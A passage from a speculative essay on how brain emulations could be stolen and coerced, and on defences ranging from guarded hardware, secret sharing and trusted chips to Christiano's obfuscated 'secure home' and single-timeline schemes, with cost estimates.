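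A captor could succeed even if only part of Caplan's conclusion holds. He can leave the captive's personality alone if he finds one opening conversation after which she works willingly for an hour, because he can then restart her from that point every hour. If the search takes 5,000 hours and he uses the result for a million hours of work, the search adds 0.005 to the cost of each hour. In the earlier example, captives produced 70% as much as willing copies, so a thief broke even only when a normal hour of work sold for 1.43. If the opening conversation makes her as productive as a willing copy, he breaks even at about 1.005 before the cost of hiding her, so even the common worker, whose hour sells for 1.1, would be worth stealing.

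Resetting a stolen copy to the same snapshot works only for short tasks that don't depend on what she learned the day before. A captor who wants a new kind of machine designed over several months has to let her remember those months, and she may use those memories to notice that something is wrong. He also has to judge the design. If she hides a flaw in it, a second copy from the same snapshot might catch the flaw, or might see what the first was doing and keep quiet.

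### Would she think it was a test?

Hanson expects emulations to agree to spend some of their time in simulations that they can't distinguish from reality at the time, partly as tests of loyalty. An emulation in an unusual situation will therefore suspect that she is in a simulation, and he thinks this will make her especially loyal and reliable. If a stranger offers her a fortune for her clan's passwords, the stranger may well be working for her clan. She refuses because she would probably lose more by accepting than the stranger could pay her.

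This would not help her against a captor who has made everything look normal, because the copy who logs in at her usual desk does not know that her situation is unusual.

Even if a captive copy notices something odd, it isn't clear that she should expect a test. Suppose her clan stages 99 false kidnappings for every real theft. If each theft led to one interrogation, the chance that hers was a test would be 99%. But a thief who interrogates 5,000 copies of her creates 5,000 real captives who all remember the same life. Together with the 99 copies being tested, that makes 5,099, of whom about 98% are real captives. This assumes that she should consider herself equally likely to be any of these copies, which not everyone would accept. If the assumption is right, she has less reason to expect a test the more times a thief can repeat the interrogation.

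A 2% chance that she is in a test might still keep her quiet if the captor offers only a small bribe and her clan punishes betrayal severely. It would probably do much less against torture. Severe pain is also evidence that the captor is real, because a clan that wants volunteers for its tests has to limit how much they hurt. If only one test in a hundred would include what is happening to her, and a real captor would certainly do it, the captive who started out 99% sure that she was in a test should now think the odds are about even. A clan could keep the suspicion alive by sometimes torturing its own members, but few people would agree to join it.

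Hanson's point seems most convincing for brief temptations and least convincing for long captivity. A captive who has decided that her captivity is real might still stay silent out of love for her clan or hatred of her captor, but her loyalty would no longer depend on thinking that someone is testing her.

A captor could exploit a stolen copy's suspicion that she is being tested by pretending to end the test. A familiar voice might congratulate her on holding out, her clan's symbol might appear on the wall, and someone might ask her to log in and sign the report. Her clan could have taught her that no genuine debriefing ever asks for a password. She would still know that rule each time the captor restarted her, so he would have to keep trying until he found a way to ask for her password that she didn't recognize.

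## How could emulations guard the machines they run on?

A stolen copy has few defences left once she is running on the thief's machine, so most of an emulation's protection has to come before the theft. An emulation is in the best position when she or someone she trusts owns her hardware, and the thief is an outsider or a dishonest employee.

In 1994 Hanson suggested that uploads worried about theft might prefer physical bodies to life inside a shared computer. They might carry their brains in "skulls" rigged to self-destruct when someone breaks in or when a command arrives. Without strong cryptography, they might not want to travel by sending themselves over a communication line. *The Age of Em* has a section on security, but in his online summary of the book Hanson wrote that many strategies are available against mind theft without naming any. He also wrote there that emulations would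 be able to see ways to manage their own brain's speed, connections, security and location, and would want reliable records of their copy history, both of which would help protect them.

### Bodies and skulls

To steal a mind housed in a physical body, a thief has to reach it in person, which is slower and easier to notice than breaking in over a network. But a small body would be easy to carry off. Hanson calculated in 1994 that an upload who thought and moved about 260 times faster than a human could have a body 7 mm tall with its brain inside, which would fit in a matchbox. He also described keeping the brain in one place and operating a body elsewhere by remote control, so that a thief who took the body would not get the mind. Hanson later estimated that emulations running a thousand times faster than humans can meet comfortably in virtual reality if they are within 15 km of each other,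 so an emulation could keep its brain in a vault and still work with people across the city.

An emulation could protect her memory without explosives in her skull by encrypting it and keeping the key in a small chip that erases the key when sensors detect someone opening the case. Banks already protect their keys with such devices, called hardware security modules. A 32-byte key can be erased almost instantly, much faster than the memory itself. Hanson assumed in 1994 that a brain model needs about 10¹⁵ bits of fast memory, or 125 terabytes, which would take about three and a half hours to overwrite at ten gigabytes a second.

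A skull like this can also kill her if she has no backup. A false alarm would be fatal, and someone could murder her by forging the command. With a snapshot from five minutes ago, she would lose only five minutes. The skull therefore makes sense mainly for someone with a backup elsewhere, but a sensible thief will then target the backup instead.

A thief might also copy an emulation's mind without opening the machine. Hanson assumed that emulations' brains would have extra wiring that let a computer cheaply read or replace the brain's state. Emulations need this wiring to change bodies, travel as data and make backups, but a thief who takes control of it can use it to copy them. An emulation could have the wiring removed, but without backups it would be about as easy to kill as a human.

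### The ways in

A thief can reach a mind on well-guarded hardware in at least six ways.

| Way in | How the thief gets the mind | What makes it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | He takes over a program that can read her memory | Running less software, and proving that it works |
| Insider | A technician or guard copies her | Needing two people for each copy, and logging every copy |
| Supply chain | Someone tampers with a chip or program before she gets it | Inspection, and buying from several makers |
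| Physical seizure | He takes the machine or attaches a device to it | Guards, encrypted memory and a self-destructing skull |
| Transmission | He records her on the way, or sends her to the wrong machine | Encryption, and checking the machine at the other end |
| Stored snapshot | He copies an archive | Encryption, and keeping fewer snapshots |

Suppose 20 technicians can each export a snapshot, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of becoming a thief. The chance that at least one does in a given year is about 2%. If every export requires two technicians, and they become thieves independently, the chance that at least two do is about 0.02%. This second estimate is probably too low, because a technician who has become a thief can try to recruit another.

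An emulation could hire copies of herself as guards. They would understand what theft means for her, since a thief who got her file would also have most of their memories. But they would share her weaknesses. A thief with an old snapshot of her could restart it until he found a story that persuaded it to open the door, then try that story on the guard.

Supply chains are hard to check because the tampering happens before the buyer receives the product. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described how a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, could insert a back door into other programs whose source code showed no sign of it. An emulation might run the same calculation on chips from two makers and compare the results. That would catch a chip that gave a wrong answer, but not one that gave the right answer while secretly sending out her memories.

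Encryption deals with most of Hanson's worry about travelling as data, because a thief who records the transmission gets only scrambled bits. But he could keep the recording until someone breaks the cipher, and he could still run the traveller then, even though a stolen password would be useless by that time. The traveller also has to be sure which machine she is travelling to, since encryption doesn't help if the thief owns the machine that decrypts her.

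### Why backups help thieves

Every snapshot that protects an emulation against death is also a copy that somebody could steal. At Hanson's rate of one snapshot every five subjective minutes, an emulation running a thousand times faster than a human could save one every 0.3 seconds. Marginal Revolution's *Neerav Kingsland on the new Robin Hanson book* (2016) quotes Kingsland, a reader of the book, as writing that copying makes death less central and that theft becomes "almost more of an issue than death".

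She can afford that many snapshots, but she doesn't have to keep them all. If her machine burns down, the latest one is the most useful, and the one from five minutes earlier adds very little. To a thief, last month's snapshot may be nearly as good as today's, since it contains the same skills and most of the same secrets. She therefore has good reason to delete old snapshots, and to encrypt each one under its own key, so that erasing the key makes any forgotten duplicate unreadable.

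The number of places matters as well. Suppose someone stores a whole snapshot at 100 sites, and each site has a 0.1% chance per year of a breach, independently of the rest. Then

chance of theft in a year = 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

She is very unlikely to die, but she should expect a theft about once a decade. She could manage with far fewer sites. If each site also has a 1% chance per year of burning down, then with two sites the yearly chance that both burn is 0.01%, and the chance of theft is only 0.2%. A third site would make it even less likely that all her copies burn, but would raise the chance of theft to 0.3%. Each added site reduces her risk from fire but increases her risk of theft, as long as every site holds a complete mind that a thief can use.

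### Splitting a mind among sites

She can get out of much of this conflict by making sure that no single site holds enough to rebuild her. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979. It treats the secret as a number S and hides it in a randomly chosen curve:

y = S + ax + bx²

Each of five sites gets one point on the curve. Any three points are enough to work out the whole curve, and so to find S, which is where the curve crosses x = 0. But for any two points, there is a curve through them for every possible value of S, so a thief with two points has learned nothing. (Real systems use remainder arithmetic to make that exact.)

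Splitting 125 terabytes this way would make each part as large as the mind itself, so she would split only the key. Each site would hold the encrypted snapshot and one part of the key. She could also use public-key encryption, in which one key encrypts data and a different key decrypts it. The machine she runs on would then need only the encrypting key to save new snapshots, and an intruder could not use that key to open her archive.

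Suppose the five sites are worse than the 100 above, with a 1% chance each of a breach in any year. A thief needs three of them. There are ten ways to choose three sites from five, so

chance of theft in a year ≈ 10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² ≈ 0.001%

including the small chance of four or five breaches. That is about one year in 100,000, from sites that are each ten times easier to breach. If the sites burn down at the same 1% rate, her chance of losing the backup is also about 0.001%, since she loses it only when three or more have gone.

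A patient thief could collect the parts over several years. If nobody replaces them, the chance that he has three after ten years is about 0.75%. The sites can guard against this by regularly adding a new random curve that is zero at x = 0, which keeps the secret the same but means that a part stolen last year can't be combined with one stolen today. If they do this every year, and old parts are useless afterwards, the ten-year chance falls to about 0.01%.

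These are illustrations rather than estimates, and both depend on the sites failing independently. Suppose there is also a 0.5% chance each year that someone finds a flaw that gives access to every site at once.

| How she is stored | Yearly theft, independent breaches only | With a 0.5% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Whole at 100 sites, 0.1% each | 9.5% | 10% |
| Whole at 2 sites, 0.1% each | 0.2% | 0.7% |
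| Any 3 of 5 sites, 1% each | 0.001% | 0.5% |

The shared flaw hardly changes the risk of theft for someone with 100 whole copies, which was already high. But it makes the split mind about 500 times more likely to be stolen, so splitting is then only slightly safer than keeping two whole copies at good sites. Adding a sixth or seventh site wouldn't help, because the flaw would expose those too.

She would do better to vary the hardware across sites. Suppose two makers each supply two sites and a third maker supplies one, and each maker's design has its own 0.5% chance of a fatal flaw. No single flaw would then expose three parts to the thief, and the chance of theft falls to about 0.04%. That is still 40 times the chance calculated for independent breaches, and the makers may well use the same software or supplier, which would raise the risk further.

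Security chips at different sites can share the same flaw. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, a paper from 2026, describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. The attackers first exploited a weakness in how the chip decrypts its firmware, which let them run their own code on its security processor. They then used faulty access controls to read the secret seed from which the chip derives the keys used to certify its state. If all five of her sites used that generation of processor, they would all be vulnerable to this attack.

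Splitting also protects an emulation only while nobody is running her. To think in the ordinary way, she has to be in one piece on some machine, and if that machine has a 0.1% chance of a breach, her total risk is at least 0.1% however she stores the backup. A thief might even force the pieces back together by destroying her machine. Three of the sites would then have to release their parts to restart her, and he could try to steal her where the parts are combined.

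### What verified software and trusted chips can do

An emulation's main machine therefore has to be secure. The strongest evidence that software can be secure comes from seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system, which controls which programs may use which memory). In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a computer-checked mathematical proof that seL4's roughly 8,700 lines of C code do what their specification requires. The proof is much stronger evidence than testing, which can show only that the tests found no mistakes. Later proofs showed that, on a correctly configured system, one program can't read or change another's data without permission.

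An emulation could use this to keep her brain in one compartment and the program that reads her mail in another. If a message took over the mail program, it still couldn't reach her memories. But the proof covers only the kernel, not the programs that run on it. The program that saves her snapshots needs permission to read her whole brain, so a bug in it could let someone steal a copy of her even if the kernel worked correctly. Proving a whole brain emulator correct would also take much more work than proving 8,700 lines of code, and someone would first have to specify what correct means.

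The proofs also assume that the hardware behaves as described. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in many Intel processors that let ordinary programs read memory the operating system had blocked them from accessing. A kernel that followed its specification could still leak data this way.

Trusted hardware is meant to help when an emulation can't fully trust the software or the people who manage the machine. According to Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail*, Intel, AMD and Nvidia now sell server chips with trusted execution environments, which aim to keep the data of a whole virtual machine or graphics processor private. The chip encrypts the data in main memory. It can also sign a statement of which code it has loaded, which is called attestation. An emulation could use this to check a distant machine before sending herself there.

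She would still have to trust several parties. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version, users trust AMD, the chip's firmware, the ciphers, and whoever physically holds the machine. In today's clouds, the company that holds the machine usually also runs the software that divides it among customers. The design is meant to protect users from attacks through that software, but it relies on the company not to tamper physically with the chip. Attestation also shows only which code the chip loaded, not whether that code has flaws.

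In 2025 several groups showed that a machine's security depends heavily on who has physical control of it. The TEE.fail and Battering RAM attacks place a small device, called an interposer, between the memory modules and the rest of the computer. They work because the chips encrypt memory predictably. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the same data at the same address produces the same encrypted text as long as the key is unchanged, and an attacker can use this to extract secrets. The parts for TEE.fail cost under $1,000, according to SecurityWeek. It works on current DDR5 memory, while Battering RAM and a similar attack called WireTap worked only on the older DDR4.

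Attackers can use TEE.fail to extract secrets, including keys used for attestation. Someone with such a key could make an unprotected computer look like a protected one. For a travelling emulation, this would be worse than a single machine that leaks secrets, because her check of the destination would succeed and she would send herself to the thief.

AMD confirmed the attack in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) but announced no fix, because it considers physical attacks outside what the product protects against. According to *TEE Anchor*, a fix would need changes to the encryption hardware inside the processor. Such a design is possible, since Intel's Client-SGX, made for consumer machines, resisted this kind of attack by varying the encryption with every write. But Client-SGX protected at most a few hundred megabytes, and Hanson's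 figure for a brain is several hundred thousand times that.

These attacks are less of a threat to an emulation running in her own guarded building. A serious thief can easily afford a thousand dollars, but he also has to get someone to the machine with the device. *TEE Anchor* notes that guarded data centres resist such attacks better for this reason. So today's trusted hardware can limit what a dishonest programmer sees, but it doesn't replace physical security. If an enemy owns the building, she needs protection that doesn't depend on who can touch the chip.

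### Does thinking faster help?

An emulation running at a thousand times human speed lives through a year in just under nine hours, so thieves working at human speed have less time to steal her in each year she experiences. If human burglars have a 1% chance of stealing her in a calendar year, her risk is 0.001% per subjective year. Hanson thinks emulations stay competitive for at most a few subjective centuries. A 300-year career would take less than four calendar months, and her total risk would be about 0.3%.

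She also has more time to react. If an alarm goes off when the burglars are ten minutes from her machine, she has about a week of her own time to decide whether to erase it. Her speed should also make it harder to secretly attach a device to her memory. The intruder would presumably have to switch her off to fit it, and if that took an hour, colleagues running at her speed would be without her for six weeks and ought to ask where she was.

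The advantage disappears if the attackers are emulations too. Let h be the chance that an attacker succeeds in one year of his own time, a his speed and s hers. When the risk is small,

risk per subjective year ≈ h × a ÷ s

If h is 1%, she faces a 0.001% risk from a human attacker but the full 1% from an attacker who runs at her speed. Hanson expects emulation speeds to cluster at levels about eight times apart, so an attacker one level above her would raise the risk to nearly 8%. This calculation applies best to hunting for software flaws, which is mostly thinking, and less well to burglary, since thinking faster doesn't make trucks or doors move faster. Very small, fast bodies would narrow the difference.

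Fast defenders can keep up with fast attackers as long as repairs, like attacks, are mostly thinking. A programmer running at a thousand times human speed needs six minutes to fix a flaw that would take a human programmer 100 hours. But if the flaw is in a chip, a factory has to make the replacement. If that takes a month, attackers running at the same speed have more than 80 years of their own time to use the flaw.

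An emulation's speed does not protect her stored snapshots. They aren't running, so their risk builds up with calendar time. If she runs a thousand times faster than a human, a snapshot left in a vault for one calendar year has been there for a thousand years of her time, and the emulation assigned to watch it may have retired centuries ago in subjective time.

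## Can cryptography protect a mind on hardware its enemy controls?

Guards and alarms no longer protect an emulation once a thief has her file and runs it in his own building. In *Secure homes for digital people* (2021), Christiano proposed changing the file itself so that a thief could run her only inside a private virtual home that she controls. A second layer, which he called the right to a single timeline, would stop the thief from rewinding her or making copies that lead separate lives.

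### Hiding a mind inside a program

Ordinary encryption protects a stored mind, but somebody normally has to decrypt the file before running it, and then the computer's owner can read it. Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it still runs but nobody can read its inner workings or secrets.

Perfect obfuscation would mean that someone who holds a program learns no more than someone who can only send it inputs and see its outputs. In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that this is impossible for programs in general. Their counterexample is, roughly, a program that outputs a secret when given a working copy of itself. Anyone who holds the obfuscated program already has such a copy, but someone who can only send it inputs can't produce one. *HOP* (Nayak, Fletcher and colleagues, 2017) gets around this result by adding secure hardware, which the user then has to trust.

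Christiano relies on a weaker kind, called indistinguishability obfuscation. Take two programs, C₀ and C₁, that are the same size and give the same output for every input. Let O be the obfuscator, and let D be any test that an attacker can afford to run, with an answer of 0 or 1. Then

| Pr[D(O(C₀)) = 1] − Pr[D(O(C₁)) = 1] | ≈ 0

In other words, the attacker can't tell which of the two programs he has. This protects a secret if another program could do the same job without containing it. The attacker then can't extract the secret, because doing so would tell him which program he had. Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (2020) how to build such an obfuscator from assumptions that cryptographers take seriously.

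This doesn't prove that obfuscation would hide a mind. Somebody would have to show that it protects the particular program that runs the mind. Christiano left that analysis to the reader as an "easy exercise", joking that these were famous last words.

### One step in the private home

The emulation, or someone she trusts, writes a simple virtual home, obfuscates it together with her mind, distributes the result, and then destroys every unprotected copy. Christiano thinks the home could use terabytes of memory without adding much to the cost of running a person, so she could live there in some luxury.

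Obfuscation of this kind applies to circuits, which are fixed calculations that take an input and finish, whereas a mind keeps going. Christiano therefore divides her life into steps:

(S[t+1], output[t]) = C(S[t], input[t])

Here S[t] is the complete state of her mind and home at step t, and C is the calculation that moves both forward. The obfuscated program is a controller that contains C and a secret key. Suppose a thief wants to tell her that her clan has abandoned her. One step works like this:

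1. The thief gives the controller her encrypted state and his message.
2. The controller checks the signature on the state. If he has changed even one bit, the check fails and the controller stops.
3. The controller decrypts the state.
4. It runs C once. Her home handles the message according to rules she has chosen, so she may read it, ignore it or pause herself.
5. The controller encrypts and signs the new state, and gives it to the thief with any reply she has decided to send.

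The thief has only the scrambled data from before and after the step, plus her reply. Her mind is readable only inside the controller, where the obfuscation should stop him from looking. He can't send pain signals to her body, record her brain activity or try out crude changes to her mind. He can put her in a copy of her office only if she has let an outside server decide what she sees, and even then she can retreat to her home.

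Cryptographers are also trying to obfuscate long-running programs more directly. *How to use Polynomially-Hard iO* (Dujmovic, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for programs that take inputs of any length, but its security guarantee covers only pairs of programs that a particular formal theory can prove equivalent.

The thief can no longer hurt her directly, but he can still stop running her, or copy the encrypted state and run it on many machines. He can also rewind her by giving the controller yesterday's state and a different message. The signature on that state is still valid, and the controller stores nothing between steps, so it can't detect that the state is old. This lets him repeat a conversation until she makes a mistake.

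A reader of Christiano's post objected that an emulation who can only retreat to her home is in solitary confinement, since her captor controls all her contact with the outside. She can pause herself, but can't make anyone start her again. Another reader replied that the thief would then have little reason to run her. This deters a thief who wants labour or secrets, but doesn't help against an enemy who would be content to delete her.

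### Allowing only one timeline

To prevent rewinding, something outside the file has to keep a record of what has already happened. In Christiano's simplest version, this is a small piece of trusted hardware containing a signing key and a counter. When an input arrives, the device signs it together with the counter's current number, then adds one to the counter. The obfuscated controller rejects any input without a valid signature and the right number.

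Suppose the thief sends message A at step 5,000. The device signs it, and she refuses to answer. He restores her earlier state and tries message B, but the device has moved on to step 5,001 and won't sign another input with the number 5,000. The only message he can use at that step is A, which will produce the same refusal every time, so he can't keep restoring her to test different messages.

The attacker learns nothing from repeating an identical run, but he can still repeat it. If emulations can feel, it matters whether 5,000 identical runs contain more experience than one, and philosophers disagree about that.

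An emulation who wants to copy herself can give the new copy the public key of another device, ideally one whose manufacturer has signed the key. She could also replace the device with a trusted friend who signs each input, if she can accept the delay.

The earlier attacks on server chips are a reason for caution, but the counter does much less than a chip that runs a whole mind, so it might be easier to protect. If a thief extracted its signing key, he could again rewind and copy her, but he still couldn't read her mind or change it.

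The single timeline also conflicts with backups. Restoring an hour-old snapshot counts as rewinding, even if her house has burned down and she has asked to be restored. One of Christiano's readers noted that a rescuer could bring the snapshot up to date by replaying every signed input since she made it, but would need a complete archive of those inputs. If the fire also destroyed the counter, nobody could sign the next input. She could let several trusted people certify that the original is gone, but a thief could then try to bribe or deceive them.

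A public ledger could keep the record instead of a device. In a 2026 essay on obfuscation, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, described copying as the one thing obfuscation can't prevent alone and thought blockchains could fill that gap, according to Unchained's *Vitalik Buterin calls obfuscation the final boss of cryptography*. An emulation could refuse each input until the ledger recorded it as the next one in her life. She would have to guard against a thief who showed her an old or forged ledger. Waiting would also be tedious, since Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds, which would feel like more than three hours to someone running at a thousand times human speed.

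### A hundred devices with two secrets each

Christiano also described a scheme with simpler hardware. Each device holds two secrets and will reveal either one, but never both. The secrets are the manufacturer's signatures, one on the device's serial number with a 0 and the other on the serial number with a 1. The emulation always has a list of 100 devices that will control her next step.

Someone who wants to run that step gives the controller an input and the serial numbers of 100 new devices for the following step. The controller puts these through a cryptographic hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string that is hard to predict or control. Here the string has 100 bits, one for each device. If the first bit is 0, the first device has to reveal its 0 secret, and if the bit is 1, it has to reveal the other. The controller moves her forward only after receiving all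 100 correct secrets.

Suppose there are four devices, and message A gives the string 0110 while message B gives 0100. For message A, the third device must reveal its 1 secret. If the thief then rewinds her and sends message B, he needs the 0 secret from the same device, which will no longer reveal it. The same problem arises with any two different strings, because they differ in at least one position.

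The scheme fails if two messages give the same string. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible strings, but a thief who can choose both messages needs only about 2⁵⁰ tries, or about a million billion. He can write many slightly different versions of each message and look for any two that give the same string, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of versions. A computer that makes a billion tries a second would take about 13 days. A real design needs a longer string. With 256 bits and 256 devices, the same search takes about 2¹²⁸ tries, which is infeasible.

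Broken devices make the search easier. If the thief has both secrets from 40 of the original 100 devices, the two strings need to match only in the other 60 positions, which takes about 2³⁰ tries, or one second. He supplies the serial numbers for each new step, so he can choose devices he has already broken. With 100 broken devices, he could answer any string at that step and try as many messages as he liked. The scheme therefore needs a longer string and devices that are very hard to break.

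It also uses up a lot of hardware. An emulation that runs at a thousand times human speed and accepts one bundle of messages per subjective hour would accept 24,000 bundles a day. Each bundle uses up 256 devices, so this would take about six million devices a day.

### A quantum memory

In Christiano's quantum version, a small quantum computer replaces the devices. It uses 100 mathematical functions, each of which gives the same output for two different inputs. For each function, the computer holds a superposition, a state that combines both inputs. Measuring the state reveals one input and destroys the superposition. Finding both inputs is too hard for any realistic attacker. The state therefore behaves much like a device with two secrets, but using it doesn't require trusting a manufacturer.

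The controller can recover both inputs. Before each step of her life, it tells the quantum computer to transform its states into a new set, and asks for measurements proving that the computer has done so and can't go back. To make a second copy of herself, she could have the computer expand its 100 secrets to 400. The controller would use up 200 to check that everything went correctly, leaving 100 for each of the two copies.

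Christiano gave this idea at least 85% odds of working, but said it would need new ideas and analysis and was much less well supported than the rest of his proposal. The idea fails against an attacker whose quantum computer is large enough to run her and her whole home in superposition, because he could then undo a step completely. It would also require querying a quantum computer for every new input, which could be slow.

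Later work on one-shot signatures makes the idea look more promising. A one-shot signature uses a quantum key that can sign only one message. If each message also named the next key, the signatures would form a chain that a thief couldn't split. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) treats obfuscation as a plausible ingredient because the computational overhead should be tolerable in its setting. However, the paper isn't about emulations, and the program that the signatures need is much smaller than a mind.

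### One-time programs and quantum copy protection

Cryptographers had studied related problems before Christiano. In 2008 Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum proposed one-time programs, which a user can run only once, on an input of his choice. The programmer assigns each wire in the program's circuit two random keys, one for 0 and one for 1, and encrypts each logic gate so that the input keys unlock only the correct output key. For each of the first wires, a device holds both keys but releases only the one the user chooses, so he gets enough keys to run the program once.

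A one-time program would suit an emulation who wanted to send a copy to answer a single question. It wouldn't suit an ordinary life, because every new input would need another program. Each program would also be huge. Encrypting a gate takes about 32 bytes with common methods. If one step used each of the 10¹⁵ bits in Hanson's brain model only once, its program would take up about 32 petabytes, 256 times as much as the brain model itself.

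Replacing the devices with quantum states doesn't solve the problem. If the output is certain, a user can run the program, read the answer without disturbing the state much, and reverse the calculation to try another input. Anne Broadbent, Gus Gutoski and Douglas Stebila showed in 2013 that, except in trivial cases, one-time programs for ordinary functions still need special hardware.

In 2009 Scott Aaronson proposed quantum copy protection, in which a seller would supply a program as a quantum state that the buyer could run as often as he liked but couldn't turn into two working copies. This relies on the fact that nobody can reliably duplicate an unknown quantum state. Aaronson pointed out that it can't protect a program if users can work out what it does by watching its answers, because they could then write their own version.

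He gave evidence that other programs could be protected, but in an idealized setting where everyone has access to a perfect black box. Prabhanjan Ananth and Rolando La Placa later showed, under standard assumptions, that no scheme can protect all of those programs in the real world. Cryptographers have since concentrated on narrower cases. *Hidden Cosets and Applications to Unclonable Cryptography* (2021) uses obfuscation to copy-protect functions that turn a secret key into random-looking output. *How to Copy-Protect Malleable-Puncturable Cryptographic Functionalities Under Arbitrary Challenge Distributions* (2025) is still about cryptographic functions.

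Nobody has shown that a mind belongs to any class of programs that copy protection covers. Even if a mind did, she and her thief would each need a quantum computer big enough to run her. Christiano's quantum scheme is more practical in this respect, because only the small secret has to be quantum and the mind can run on an ordinary computer. Copy protection also allows repeated use by design, so a thief limited to one working copy might still question it repeatedly from the same starting point.

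### What it would cost

Christiano guessed that obfuscating a whole mind would slow it down by a factor closer to ten billion than to ten. If the factor were ten billion, an emulation that would otherwise run at human speed would take more than 300 years to experience one second.

He therefore suggested a design that needs less computation, using homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on encrypted data without decrypting it. The thief's computer would simulate her brain while her state stayed encrypted, and would produce a short proof that it had done the calculation correctly. A small obfuscated controller would check the proof and decrypt only what she had chosen to say. Without this check, the thief could have the controller decrypt her memories.

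Christiano guessed that homomorphic encryption might eventually be 100 to 1,000 times slower than ordinary computing. He hoped that methods designed for brain simulation could do better, because they would have to hide the state of the brain but not the fact that the computer was simulating one. He wouldn't be surprised if the total slowdown were a factor of 2, but he also thought a factor of 10 or 10,000 quite plausible. These are one expert's guesses, and nobody has built even a small version of the whole system.

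Researchers at the Ethereum Foundation are working on a similar design for smaller programs. In *Scalable Private World Computer via Root iO*, Suegami and Bottazzi (2025) combine homomorphic encryption and short proofs with one small obfuscated circuit that many programs can share. They write that the missing parts include practical ways to check the encrypted computation and to verify proofs inside the obfuscated circuit.

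The controller is small compared with a mind, but it is far beyond what anyone can obfuscate today. In their June 2025 project proposal, *MachinaIO*, Sora and Enrico reported that their code could handle only a few input bits, whereas suitable proofs are more than 10 kilobytes (80,000 bits). *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, a newsletter article about the project, reports that a 4-bit circuit required more than six hours and a 50-gigabyte file.

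Even that test left out much of the full method. In *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop*, Suegami (2025) acknowledged that the code hid a key rather than the entire circuit, and that its security settings might be too optimistic.

Progress on paper has been faster, although the earlier methods required an extreme amount of computation. In *Diamond iO*, Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) replaced one slow part of those methods with a version they estimated would run at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster. That part now accounts for less than 10⁻³¹ per cent of the estimated running time, most of which is spent on decryption. If the improved part took a nanosecond, the whole calculation would still take over 10²⁴ seconds, about two million times the age of the universe. This fits with Buterin's remark, quoted by Unchained, that cautious security settings give running times "longer than the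 lifetime of the universe". He still expected researchers and AI tools to reduce the computation required by orders of magnitude.

PSE's 2026 roadmap, *Machina iO*, scheduled the first obfuscation with at least 64 input bits for the third quarter. Work on checking proofs inside an obfuscated circuit was to begin in the fourth quarter and continue into 2027. Sixty-four bits is less than a thousandth of the input that a 10-kilobyte proof needs.

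Homomorphic encryption is much closer to practical use. Each operation adds a little random noise to the encrypted data, and the computer has to refresh the data before the noise makes it unreadable. Refreshing takes much of the computing time. *Wednesday, August 12*, USENIX's programme for a 2026 security conference, includes a method that refreshes values in batches.

Special chips could help more. Chip designers have estimated that homomorphic encryption is 10,000 to 100,000 times slower than ordinary computing when both run on standard processors. In 2022 Nikola Samardzic and colleagues published a design for a chip called CraterLake, which in simulations ran encrypted programs about 4,600 times faster than a 32-core processor. Encrypted programs on CraterLake might therefore be only about 2 to 22 times slower than unencrypted programs on a standard processor. But emulations would probably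 run on special chips even without encryption, so encryption could still slow them down by a factor of thousands.

### Who could afford to be safe?

Even a twofold slowdown would be too expensive for many emulations. Suppose an hour of an emulation's experience costs 1 to run without protection. With protection it would cost 2, because it would need twice the computing. The common worker whose hour sells for 1.1 couldn't pay for that. An emulation earning 4 an hour, the top of Hanson's estimate, could, but she would have 2 left after running costs instead of 3. She might also lose her job to an equally good worker who goes without protection and charges less.

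The slowdown also affects the thief, because he can run her only through the controller. In the earlier example, a captive produced 70% as much as a willing worker, and the thief broke even when a normal hour sold for 1.43.

| Slowdown | Cost of a protected hour | Price at which a thief breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.43 |
| 2 times | 2 | 2.86 |
| 10 times | 10 | 14.3 |
| 10,000 times | 10,000 | about 14,300 |

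The 70% is probably too high for someone in a private home, because he can't hurt her and she can ignore him. So a stolen file that works only with a tenfold slowdown would be nearly worthless for labour, even if rewinding were still possible.

Protection makes the most sense for rare specialists. If an hour of a specialist's work costs 1 to run and must earn another 2 to repay her training, her clan has to charge 3. A twofold slowdown from the protection raises that price to 4, and the clan can still recover its investment if customers will pay it. A tenfold slowdown raises the price to 12, and most customers would presumably look for someone else.

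An emulation could save money by using protection only on machines she doesn't trust. If she spends 1% of her time on them and protection slows her tenfold, her average hourly cost rises by 9%. With a thousandfold slowdown, it rises to about 11 times the original. In either case she still has an unprotected copy at home, and a thief who steals it doesn't have to deal with the controller.

### What the mathematics leaves out

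Cryptography can't protect her from mistakes in the home's software. A thief who has the file can try trillions of malicious inputs, and he needs only one that makes the home reveal her code. Christiano thinks today's programming methods could make only an extremely simple home safe enough. He expects that, in the long run, writing a secure home will be easier than making the cryptography fast.

A thief might instead persuade her to reveal the code. Christiano suggested she could give up the ability to inspect it, so she would have nothing to hand over. But this would also make it harder for her to check what somebody had done to her, and she could still tell the thief her secrets.

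One reader of the post suggested that a thief could also train an AI model on her conversations and use it to predict how she would respond to inputs he hadn't tried. The single timeline would stop him from rewinding her, but he could still practise on the model as often as he liked, then use his one real attempt on whatever had worked best. His success would depend on how closely the model resembled her. She could reduce the risk by saying less to strangers, though that would make it harder to form friendships.

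Copies made before the protection began are a more basic problem. Every scanned mind begins as an unprotected file, and the laboratory that made the scan could have kept a copy. So could whoever obfuscates the file. Suegami and Bottazzi describe a way to divide the obfuscation among several parties so that it stays secure if at least one is honest. That might protect the controller's secret key, but it wouldn't remove a copy the laboratory had already made. In the quantum scheme, a thief with such a copy could set up a separate quantum secret for each duplicate, and each would then have its own valid timeline.

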